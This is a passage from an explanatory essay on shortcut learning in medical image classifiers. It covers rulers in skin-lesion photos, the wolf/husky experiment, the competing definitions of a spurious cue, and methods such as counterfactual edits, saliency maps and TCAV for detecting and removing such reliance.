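A more famous classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, but researchers had deliberately trained it to do this. For *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They wanted to test whether people would notice the fault, and whether explanations of the classifier's answers would help. Of 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing some of its answers, and only 3 still did after seeing which parts of each photograph had influenced it. Because the fault was deliberate, the experiment cannot show that such faults arise by accident.

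Retellings of the story often leave out that the fault was deliberate, even in careful research on shortcuts. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, for example, cite it as an example of a "high performance system", and Howard and colleagues mention it as a known problem of a deep-learning model.

There is even less evidence for the tank story. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network seemed to work, but then someone noticed that all the photographs with tanks had been taken in one kind of weather and all the others in another, so it had learned to recognise the weather. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many retellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original report of the experiment. The versions also disagree about details such as which photographs were sunny. Something like it could have happened, but the story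 is not a documented case.

### Do newer medical models have the same fault?

Recent audits still find classifiers relying on spurious cues. *Mask of Truth*, published in 2025, hid different parts of medical images and measured how well networks did with the rest. For chest X-rays, the results gave strong evidence that networks relied on irrelevant regions. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the scores showed no sign of a shortcut, but the paper warns that a network may still use the wrong feature within the right region.

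Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained once on a broad collection of data and then adapted to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that a shortcut in such a model can spread to all the tasks that developers build on it. There is some evidence for this in pathology. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), compared ten foundation models and found that all of them strongly represented the medical centre that a slide came from. Biological features outweighed the centre in only one model, and only slightly. When models misidentified the type of cancer, they tended to confuse the slide with slides of other cancers from the same centre. This suggests that information about the centre affected the models' answers, which its presence alone would not prove.

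For models that combine images and text, the evidence is less direct. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), an audit that included both general and medically adapted models, reports that good average accuracy can hide a collapse on particular findings. Because labels in the NIH collection come from written reports and can be wrong, the researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) connects failures of chest X-ray classifiers to properties of the image signal that hospital records do not contain. Both papers describe groups of images on which models do badly. These results alone do not show that the models rely on a spurious cue, because models may also do badly on a group of images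 when the disease is hard to see.

### How common is the fault?

These cases don't show how often classifiers rely on shortcuts. Researchers look for shortcuts where they expect to find them. DeGrave and colleagues chose studies with the potential for "worst-case confounding", and the Dartmouth team chose predictions that could have no medical basis. A paper about a failure is also probably easier to publish than one about a classifier that passed, so ten published failures could come from tests of a dozen models or of a thousand. On the other hand, many shortcuts may remain unknown because nobody has looked for them, especially since most developers in the review of multimodal medical models did no external validation.

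The chest X-ray cases are also less independent than they seem. Zech, DeGrave and Oakden-Rayner all used the same 112,120 NIH images, so a peculiarity of that collection could affect all three. The studies still add to one another because they found different cues: the hospital, the letters on the image and the chest drain.

Howard and colleagues come closest to measuring how often this happens, because they tested a list of 58 features and reported the successes as well as the failures. Of the 56 features that networks could predict in the usual test, 36% were no longer detectable at unfamiliar institutions. But this figure comes from one archive that combined slides from many laboratories, and many of the features were hard to predict in the first place, so it is weak evidence of how often finished medical products rely on shortcuts.

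DeGrave writes that the extent of such behaviour in medical-image systems "is not known". The US Food and Drug Administration has approved hundreds of machine-learning systems, so in principle researchers could draw a random sample and test each one for a list of cues fixed in advance. However, it is often difficult to get access to the products and to suitable images. DeGrave and colleagues could not audit several published COVID-19 models because the data were not public.

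## Is using the cue always a mistake?

A ruler in a photograph may mean that a doctor was worried about the lesion, and its marks show the lesion's size. Whether a classifier should use either piece of information depends on what the classifier is for.

### Suspicion and size as evidence

A doctor who lays down a ruler may know something that the photograph doesn't show, and hospital records suggest how informative doctors' behaviour can be. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained networks on 42.9 million hospital admissions. The networks were given demographic data, facts known at admission and first-day charges, which list the tests and drugs that doctors ordered but not the results. They predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for an earlier published model that used full records, including test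 results and notes.

The two figures come from different hospitals, and the demographic and admission data already accounted for most of the performance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the doctors' decisions. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) cites more direct evidence from Agniel and colleagues, who found that for 68% of the laboratory tests they studied that were associated with mortality, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did.

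The size of a lesion is more conventional evidence. Dermatologists treat a diameter above 6 mm as a warning sign, but a photograph shows the diameter only if its scale is known. *GraphDerm* (Yousefzadeh, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recovers the scale from a ruler. One network marks the ruler's lines, and the program counts how many pairs of marked pixels lie at each distance. These counts peak at the spacing of the ruler's marks, and a second network converts them into pixels per millimetre. The researchers trained the system on images to which they had digitally added rulers, so they knew the correct scale. Its average error was 1.5 pixels, but the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 6.6, so some estimates must have been far off.

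The system uses the scale and an outline of the lesion to calculate the lesion's area, perimeter and spread in millimetres. Yousefzadeh and colleagues then linked 2,166 images in a graph, with stronger links between lesions that were similar in these three measures and in the patient's age, sex, body site and source dataset. A classifier that used the links had an AUC of 0.981 across eight diagnoses, compared with 0.944 for one that used only the images. With random links, the AUC was 0.933, so the improvement depended on which lesions were linked.

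Yousefzadeh and colleagues did not report a test without the size measures, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from scale. Some of it may come from the source dataset, which could be a spurious cue like the hospital in the pneumonia study. They also did not test the system at an outside clinic or check its measurements against experts' measurements of real rulers.

Still, GraphDerm shows that a program can use a ruler for measurement. All the images in its graph seem to contain a ruler, so the presence of one could not help separate the diagnoses there. Novoa's account of the Stanford classifier, by contrast, concerned whether a ruler was present, regardless of its marks.

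### When a model repeats the doctor's suspicion

Suppose a doctor learns that a mole has doubled in size, puts the chance of cancer at 40% and lays a ruler beside it. The network detects the ruler and multiplies its odds of cancer by 6, as in the 1,000-lesion example. If the doctor treats the network's result as independent evidence and also multiplies her odds by 6, her estimate rises to 80%, although she has no new information about the mole.

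Badgeley and colleagues studied this problem with a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays. It had an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. They then selected test images so that patients with and without fractures were similar in personal traits, such as age and recent falls, and in hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The AUC fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. On the ordinary test images, the network could apparently predict fractures from traces of how the hospital had handled the patient.

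To simulate a doctor who adds the network's answer to what she already knows, Badgeley and colleagues combined the two as if they were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.87 without the network and 0.91 for a model that learned from everything together. The network's answer helped, and the double counting lowered the AUC only slightly. But the AUC would not show whether the patients' estimated risks had become too high. Not every hip-fracture network relies on such cues. When Badgeley and colleagues tested another one in a similar way, its AUC stayed at 0.99, though they had fewer variables to match patients on.

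A doctor's suspicion can also turn out to be wrong. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. A model that relies on the fact that the test was ordered may still rate the patient as high-risk.

The model may then change what doctors do. In the same example, the warning could lead the doctor to take unusual steps to find its cause, and the new records would no longer resemble the training data. With rulers, the same mismatch would arise if clinics followed the Heidelberg team's advice and kept measuring marks out of the picture. A network that had learned to treat a missing ruler as a sign of lower risk would then underestimate every patient's risk.

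### Three criteria for a spurious cue

Researchers disagree about what makes a cue spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common approach, used in 126 papers, was to check whether the correlation holds on new data.

Under the causal criterion, a cue is spurious if it neither causes the label nor results from it. *Spawrious* (2023), which tests image classifiers on misleading backgrounds, defines a spurious cue in nearly the same way, as a correlated but non-causal feature. Whether a ruler is spurious depends on what "label" means. If it means the disease, the ruler is not spurious, because it is an indirect effect of the disease, through the doctor's suspicion. If it means the biopsy result, the ruler is neither a cause nor an effect, but the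 same is true of the lesion's size and ragged border. Either way, the criterion does not separate the ruler from ordinary symptoms.

It works better for scenery, since grass doesn't turn an animal into a cow. But it can also rule out reliable cues. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness.

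By the second criterion, a cue is spurious if its relation to the label changes between places of use. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls a feature $X$ stable if

$$Y \perp E \mid X$$

where $Y$ is the label and $E$ is the environment, such as a clinic. This means that once we know the feature, knowing the clinic does not change the probability of cancer. In the 1,000-lesion example, 72% of lesions with a ruler are malignant. At a clinic that always includes a ruler, the figure is 30%, so the cue is unstable.

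Taken literally, this definition is too strict. Suppose another clinic uses rulers in exactly the same way, but only 5% of its lesions are malignant. The share of malignant lesions among those with a ruler falls to 24%, so the ruler counts as unstable. A ragged border would count as unstable for the same reason. A more useful measure is how often the cue appears within each diagnosis, which is the same at both clinics.

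A lesion's size in millimetres should pass this revised test more easily than its share of the picture, which also depends on how far away the camera is. Scenery may pass in one setting and fail in another. Grass could be a dependable sign of cows for a camera fixed above a pasture, but not in holiday photographs. Bell and Wang note that researchers rarely specify the settings in which a correlation should hold. Without such limits every cue would be spurious, because no correlation holds in every possible setting.

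An unstable cue can still be useful if its relationship to the label is relearned in each new environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that a model can do this without new labels, by using its predictions from stable features as provisional labels. One condition is that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label and the environment. Rulers violate this condition if doctors choose which lesions to measure by how the lesions look.

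The third criterion is whether the designers intended the model to use the cue. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical questions with images, uses this criterion. Under its instructions to annotators, a visible device is a confirmed risk if it can point to the right answer "without the intended medical reasoning", but intended clinical evidence is not a shortcut. By this standard, the ruler is legitimate in GraphDerm, whose designers wanted to measure lesions, and spurious in a classifier that was supposed to judge only the skin. Lesion size in millimetres is legitimate in both if the classifier's designers wanted it to follow the usual signs of melanoma.

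Whether designers intend a model to use scenery may depend on little more than the list of labels. Bell and Wang give the example of a photograph of an angler holding a tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet labels it "tench" and has no label for "angler", so everything except the fish counts as background. Designers' intentions can also be mistaken. If they wanted a home-screening app to use rulers as a sign of a doctor's suspicion, the app would still fail, because no doctor takes the photographs.

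### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the designers' intention into a precise requirement. The analyst first names something that should not affect the answer, $Z$, such as whether there is a ruler. $X(z)$ is the photograph that would have resulted if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

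$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$. In other words, the same lesion must get the same score with and without a ruler. The definition does not determine what belongs in $Z$. Veitch and colleagues write that whether a dependence is spurious is "a problem-specific judgement" that each analyst must make for a particular use.

Researchers usually have only one photograph of each lesion, so they can't check this equation directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a consequence that ordinary data can reveal. When the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, an invariant model must satisfy

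$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

The scores must have the same distribution with and without a ruler, both among malignant lesions and among benign ones. The requirement can be different when the features cause the label, as in predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful. Here $Z$ might be whether the review is positive. If $Z$ and the label are related through a common cause, such as the type of product, the scores must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall, without separating them by label.

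A model can pass such a test without being invariant, because the test compares distributions rather than individual photographs. A model that ignores rulers could also fail the test. If doctors measure the malignant lesions that look worst, the model will give higher scores to malignant lesions with a ruler than to those without one. The causal diagrams in the paper exclude this situation, and Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard more information than it should when it occurs.

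Requiring perfect invariance rules out some legitimate uses of a cue. A model that reads the scale from a ruler will sometimes change its answer when the ruler is removed, because it can no longer measure the lesion. It therefore fails the requirement, even if it uses the ruler only as a dermatologist would. Veitch and colleagues prove more generally that the best invariant model may have to ignore information that is useful everywhere. For the ruler, an analyst could avoid the problem by giving the model the scale separately with both versions of the photograph. Any remaining difference between the scores would then come from something other than the measurement.

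### Features that predict well but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, provide evidence that a cue can make no sense to people without being spurious. They took images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a new class for each at random. They then altered each image almost invisibly until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, and used that class as its label. To a person, the resulting pictures looked wrongly labelled, such as a dog labelled "cat".

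Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these altered pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. A little of this might have come from visible features that the alterations had slightly changed. In a second version, they gave all images of one class the same wrong label, so the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The nearly invisible patterns must therefore predict the correct class in ordinary photographs too. They argue that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

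*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that researchers who at first doubted these results ended up replicating them. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the original training photographs. Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature as one that correlates with the label in a given distribution of data, so the ruler in the 1,000-lesion example qualifies. Their experiment shows that patterns people can't see predict the label within a collection, but a doctor needs to know whether those patterns also predict it at her clinic.

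Later work suggests that such patterns are a mixture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns linked to recognisable features from others that are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, which counts a feature as useful only if it helps under different kinds of training, and argues that the patterns Ilyas and colleagues studied are not real features by this test.

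The objection is sound against anyone who rejects a cue only because people wouldn't use it. An invisible pattern in the skin that predicted melanoma at every clinic would be a valuable discovery. The objection is weak against the second criterion, which doesn't require people to understand the cue.

### What an evaluator needs to know

The second of the three criteria is the easiest for an evaluator to apply. She can compare how often rulers appear with malignant and benign lesions in the training data and in the clinics where doctors will use the classifier. If the rates differ between the two settings, the cue is spurious for that use, though this doesn't show that the model relies on it. To apply the causal criterion, she would have to find out why each photograph contains a ruler, and she can't learn the designers' intentions from the data.

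To make this comparison, she needs a statement of the intended use. It should cover what the label stands for, who will take the photographs, and what equipment and instructions they will have. It should also cover what the person receiving the model's answer already knows, because even a cue whose relation to cancer never changes may only repeat that person's own suspicion. If the model may use an object for one purpose but not another, such as using a ruler's scale to judge size but not its presence as a sign of cancer, the designers have to state that too.

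Suppose a hospital wants to sort photographs from family doctors so that dermatologists see the most urgent cases first. If these doctors use rulers mainly for lesions that worry them, a ruler is a sign of concern that the hospital might not otherwise have, and using it could help patients. In an app for photographs taken at home, relying on rulers would be a shortcut, because no doctor decided which lesions to measure. Even at the hospital, the cue might stop working once family doctors noticed that a ruler moved their patients up the queue. The hospital would do better to ask them on the referral form how worried they are.

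## How can one find out what a model relies on?

An evaluator who knows that rulers are a spurious cue at her clinic still has to find out whether the classifier relies on them. The most direct way is to add a ruler to a photograph, or remove one, while changing nothing else, and see whether the classifier's output changes.

### A counterfactual test from start to finish

Suppose the evaluator has photographs of six benign lesions, none with a ruler. She makes two edited copies of each, one with a ruler next to the lesion and one with a blank strip of the same size and colour in the same place. The strip is a neutral object, because nothing in the training data links it to either diagnosis. The classifier scores all 18 images and flags those above 0.5.

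| Lesion | Original | With ruler | With blank strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The ruler raises the score by 0.27 on average and the strip by 0.08. The classifier does not flag five lesions in the original photographs. Three of these five score above the threshold with the ruler, and one does with the strip.

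Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, call this share of flipped decisions the spurious score. For two classes it is

$$P(\text{flagged with the cue} \mid \text{not flagged without it})$$

which is 0.6 for the ruler and 0.2 for the strip. The evaluator should report the average change in score as well, because the two can diverge. If all the lesions had scored below 0.1, a rise of 0.27 would flip none of them, while a rise of 0.02 can flip many lesions that score just under the threshold.

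The strip's effect suggests that about 0.08 of the 0.27 rise could come from pasting any object into the picture, which leaves 0.19 for the ruler's marks. This subtraction is only approximate, and to interpret it she needs to know how common rulers were in the training photographs. If there were many, the strip is less like the training data than the ruler is, so subtracting the strip's effect removes too much. If there were none, the remaining 0.19 is not a learned link between rulers and cancer, and the unfamiliar marks may be disrupting the network's output. Retraining the network without the cue, as Nauta and colleagues did with coloured patches, is a better control, but it requires access to the training data.

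Six lesions are far too few, since a difference of three flips to one could easily be chance. A proper test would use hundreds of lesions and several kinds of ruler, because the Heidelberg scale bars differed greatly in their effects. The evaluator would also make the reverse edit, removing real rulers by filling the area with artificial skin. As a control, she can fill an equally large area that never had a ruler.

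When editing a cue changes a classifier's output, the cue may not be the cause, because the edit may have changed something else too. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, cut out 150 skin lesions and placed each on six synthetic skin backgrounds, from very light to dark brown. An ordinary classifier changed its decision in 19.8% of cases, and one they had trained on images with such backgrounds did so in 5.4%. They take this as evidence that the ordinary classifier had used skin tone as a shortcut. But the program that cut out the lesions matched dermatologists' outlines only moderately well, so some edits may have altered the lesion too. The ordinary classifier had also never been trained on synthetic backgrounds, so it may have reacted to their unfamiliarity. In a related test, a third classifier, trained on random backgrounds that did not imitate skin tones, did about as well as the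 one trained on skin-tone backgrounds (81.6% accuracy against 81.0%). Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on edited pictures in general. A useful control would be to measure how often the decision changes on the synthetic background closest to the patient's own skin tone.

### Using only part of the information

If an evaluator can't edit a cue convincingly, she can train a simple model to predict the label from only the cue. The rule that predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone was a baseline of this kind. A high score shows that the cue carries information about the label in this dataset, but not that the network uses it. A low score can be more informative, because it suggests that the cue is too weak to explain the network's performance.

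In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used such baselines to investigate how their networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on data from sources not used in training, although radiologists widely believed the task to be almost impossible. Body build and disease, which the networks might have used to infer race, were much weaker predictors: body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build 0.65.

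These baselines make it unlikely that the listed characteristics explain the result, but they don't rule out related ones. For example, an X-ray shows much more about a patient's build than body-mass index does. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* came to a different conclusion about ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The paper's experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from known confounders. Both findings could be right, since X-rays and ultrasound videos show different things.

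An evaluator can also hide the object of interest, as in the experiments that put black boxes over lesions, although the size of the box could itself hint at the diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues hid parts of X-rays using a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference to predictions of race, and in most cases a single square was almost as useful as the whole image. The information about race was therefore spread widely over the image, so covering one suspicious area would not have removed it.

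The result of covering the lesion with a black box depends on whether the evaluator retrains the network. Running the original classifier on the covered images tests the right model, but the box may affect its predictions simply because it is unfamiliar. Training a new network on covered images avoids this problem, but it shows which cues the data contain, not which the original classifier uses.

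### Scores broken down by group

An evaluator who has recorded which photographs contain rulers can compare the classifier's error rates on malignant and benign lesions, with and without a ruler. We would expect a classifier that relies on rulers to miss cancers mainly when there is no ruler and to raise false alarms mainly when there is one. But the groups may also differ in other ways, for example if doctors measure the malignant lesions that look worst.

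In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) set a network's threshold so that it wrongly reported "no finding" for 20% of all patients whose X-rays did show something. In one collection, this error rate was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients. When they resampled the test images so that the racial groups were balanced and similar in age and disease rates, the error rates became 21% and 20%. Much of the gap therefore came from differences in the make-up of the groups. Some gaps remained for another finding, fluid around the lungs.

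### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affected the output. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel $x_p$, how much the score $f(x)$ would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

$$M_p = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

Other methods average this over noisy copies of the image or use the network's internal activations. If a method highlights the ruler, the evaluator has a reason to suspect that the model relies on it.

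To test how reliable this is, Adebayo and colleagues built networks with known faults. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. They added a cue to the training images of one class, which was either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as faulty if its spurious score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue. They then compared saliency maps by a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones nearly 0. For the tag on hand X-rays, the results across four kinds of map were as follows:

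| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks, both on images without the tag | 0.35 to 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the faulty network used it. But they also partly highlighted it for networks that ignored it, so a highlighted tag doesn't always mean that the network relies on it. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

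The comparison on images without the tag represents an engineer who doesn't know about the cue and happens to examine images that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. The evidence for this is clearest for Guided Backprop, whose maps from the two networks had a similarity of 0.75. For the other three methods the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so those maps did differ between the networks. Still, an engineer with only the faulty network has no normal map for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

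They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For the faulty classifier, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw saliency maps, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible spurious cues. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Explanations worked much better in the earlier experiment with wolves and huskies. The cue there was snow, which is easy to recognise once highlighted.

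A recent study of skin images shows how hard a map can be to interpret. Attia and Mukherjee used HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images in which a ruler often appears in the upper right corner. Their maps, made with a method called Grad-CAM++, consistently highlighted the ruler. They attribute this to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. If they are right, the map would highlight the ruler even for a classifier that ignores it, much as the maps of Adebayo and colleagues did with the hospital tag. But a classifier that relied on rulers would produce the same highlight. To find out which explanation is correct, one would have to remove the ruler from the image and check whether the score changes. Attia and Mukherjee instead set the map to zero in that corner, which removes the highlight but cannot show whether the classifier uses the ruler.

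They also tested whether the maps were stable by adding noise to 3,000 training images. The noise was too faint for people to see, but the map changed considerably for 24.8% of the images. An unstable map is poor evidence about what the classifier uses, and even a stable one can be misleading, because faint noise doesn't move the edges of a ruler.

### Patterns across many explanations

Looking through thousands of maps one by one is impractical. The team that found the horse watermark also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters the maps from a whole dataset so that a person can examine a few images from each cluster. Maps that highlight the same corner should fall into the same cluster, even if nobody was looking for a watermark. A cluster shows that its maps share a pattern, but that pattern may be an error in the maps. If Grad-CAM++ responds to the edges of rulers, maps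 of images with a ruler in the upper right corner could form a distinct cluster even if the rulers have no effect on the diagnosis. A cue that appears in a different place each time may not form a cluster.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, applied a similar idea to sound and described the patterns in words. They chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips in which the target sound always came with its companion, and another on clips without the companion. They then silenced or masked short segments of each clip to see which affected the classifier's answer most, and kept the top tenth. Six audio-language models described these segments, and a language model summarised the descriptions of 30 clips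 per class. A concept counted only if at least three of the six models supported it.

They compared recall with and without each companion to determine which ones the classifiers had learned to use. Recall here is the average of the share of target clips recognised and the share of other clips correctly rejected.

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without companion | Concept found for the companion |
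|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The classifiers had learned four of the five correlations, and the method clearly identified three of these. Its description of the fourth, wind, was vague, though someone who listened to the clips might have worked out what it meant.

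Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but the evidence for this is thin. The method found no companion concepts for the classifiers trained without companions, which is unsurprising if the clips examined for them contained no such sounds. Only the dog classifier had a companion in its training clips that it apparently did not use, so this is a single test. The method also produced unexpected concepts that the researchers did not count as false alarms, including "beep" and "explosion" for applause. They think the beeps were bits of music cut short and the models had mistaken dense applause for an explosion. An auditor who did not know how the researchers had built the datasets would have had to investigate each of these concepts.

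### Concept-based methods

Instead of looking at pixels, an evaluator can ask how a concept such as "ruler" affects the network's internal activations. In a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), she collects example images with and without rulers and records the activations $a$ that they produce in one layer. She then finds the direction $v$ in which the two sets differ. If $h(a)$ is the malignancy score that the rest of the network calculates from these activations, the TCAV score is the share of malignant images for which

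$$\nabla h(a) \cdot v > 0$$

so that moving the activations slightly towards "ruler" raises the malignancy score. A high share suggests that the network connects rulers with cancer. The direction may, however, capture something else that the example images have in common. If all the ruler photographs come from one clinic, $v$ could represent that clinic's lighting.

In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when tested for them, and was less prone to false alarms than saliency maps, but it had trouble with the blurred background. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, the faulty networks looked like the normal ones. In the user study, only TCAV led people to reject the faulty classifier, with a median rating of 2, and only when the researchers had told them about possible cues.

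### Encoding a cue and using it

A network encodes a cue if its internal activations contain information about the cue, and uses the cue if that information affects its answer. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that medical models can predict race and "appear to make use of this capability". Their own experiments showed only that networks can learn to predict race. They based the claim about use on earlier studies that had found different error rates for different racial groups.

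To test whether a disease classifier encodes race, researchers usually freeze it, replace its last layer and train the new layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues argue that success in this test is necessary but not sufficient to show that the classifier uses race. For example, suppose a network has two internal features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and calculates its disease score as $x_1 + x_2$, while $x_1 - x_2$ indicates race. A new last layer can then predict race perfectly. But raising $x_1$ by 1 and lowering $x_2$ by 1 changes $x_1 - x_2$ by 2 and leaves the disease score unchanged.

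In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues test whether a network uses a cue by changing how strongly the network encodes it. They gave a chest X-ray network a second output that predicted the patient's age. During training, they could strengthen this output's influence on the features that both outputs shared, or reverse it so that the features became worse at predicting age. They trained 125 networks, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings, and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age. Brown and colleagues call an effect of age a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, which differs from the definition based on a change between training and use.

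For fluid around the lungs, networks that encoded age more strongly were somewhat less fair (rank correlation of magnitude 0.22, p = 0.016). Removing some training images so that patients with fluid were on average 11 years older than those without raised the correlation to 0.67. Balancing the ages left no significant correlation. Encoding alone would have been a poor guide to unfairness, because among networks that could predict age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after biased training. In another collection, networks that encoded race more strongly were also less fair in detecting an enlarged heart, and some of the fairer networks performed just as well as the original.

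The test can also give evidence against a shortcut. Brown and colleagues applied it to a skin-condition classifier. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly and was worse at recognising acne in older patients. Yet changing the encoding of age had no significant effect on this unfairness (p = 0.07), and they conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.18 in size, close to the 0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the X-ray networks. The test also does not measure the size of a shortcut's effect, and it examines a family of newly trained networks instead of the finished product.

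### Cues nobody has thought of

Most of these methods work only if the evaluator already suspects a particular cue. To test for rulers, for example, she has to insert one, label the images that contain one or vary how strongly a network encodes it. If she adds a realistic ruler to images of 100 unflagged lesions and the model's classification never changes, a ruler would probably change it for fewer than 3% of similar lesions, but she still doesn't know whether the model relies on ink or the type of camera.

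Hiding the lesion, clustering maps and describing influential segments in words can all suggest cues that nobody had listed. Researchers disagree about how well explanations work for this purpose. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, while Adebayo and colleagues were more pessimistic. An explanation can only suggest a cue, and a counterfactual edit is still the better way to confirm that the model relies on it.

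Both steps may miss some cues. In the X-ray experiments, Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the information about race to any particular region or level of detail. After they filtered out all but the finest detail, their radiologists could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays, yet networks could still predict race from them. If a diagnosis depended on a pattern like that, a saliency map could highlight it without the evaluator recognising it, and she would not know what to edit.

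## Can the reliance be removed?

Developers who know that their classifier relies on rulers can edit the photographs, change how much each photograph counts in training, or change what the training rewards. These remedies usually reduce the reliance but don't remove it. Most also need cue labels, so someone has to record which photographs contain a ruler.

### Changing the photographs

In the Heidelberg ink experiment, cropping the ink out of the photographs reduced false alarms to below their level before the skin was marked. But *Skin Deep Unlearning* notes that an experienced dermatologist has to do the cropping, because a careless crop can remove something important, and that this takes time and money. Nauta and colleagues painted over the coloured patches in their images instead. This keeps the rest of the picture, but a network may learn to recognise traces of the paint.

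Segmentation goes further, using a program to outline the lesion and blank out everything else. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (2021) tested this on networks that distinguish melanomas from nevi. The researchers used two training collections, HAM10000 and images from the ISIC 2017 challenge, which contain more rulers, ink and other artefacts than HAM10000 does. For each collection, they trained five networks on whole photographs and five on segmented ones. Of the 688 test images, 200 came from the same source as the training images and 488 from elsewhere. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

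| Training images | Same source | Other sources | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, whole | 89.4% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| HAM10000, segmented | 87.6% | 69.9% | 75.6% |
| ISIC, whole | 80.0% | 77.6% | 78.3% |
| ISIC, segmented | 77.1% | 78.2% | 77.4% |

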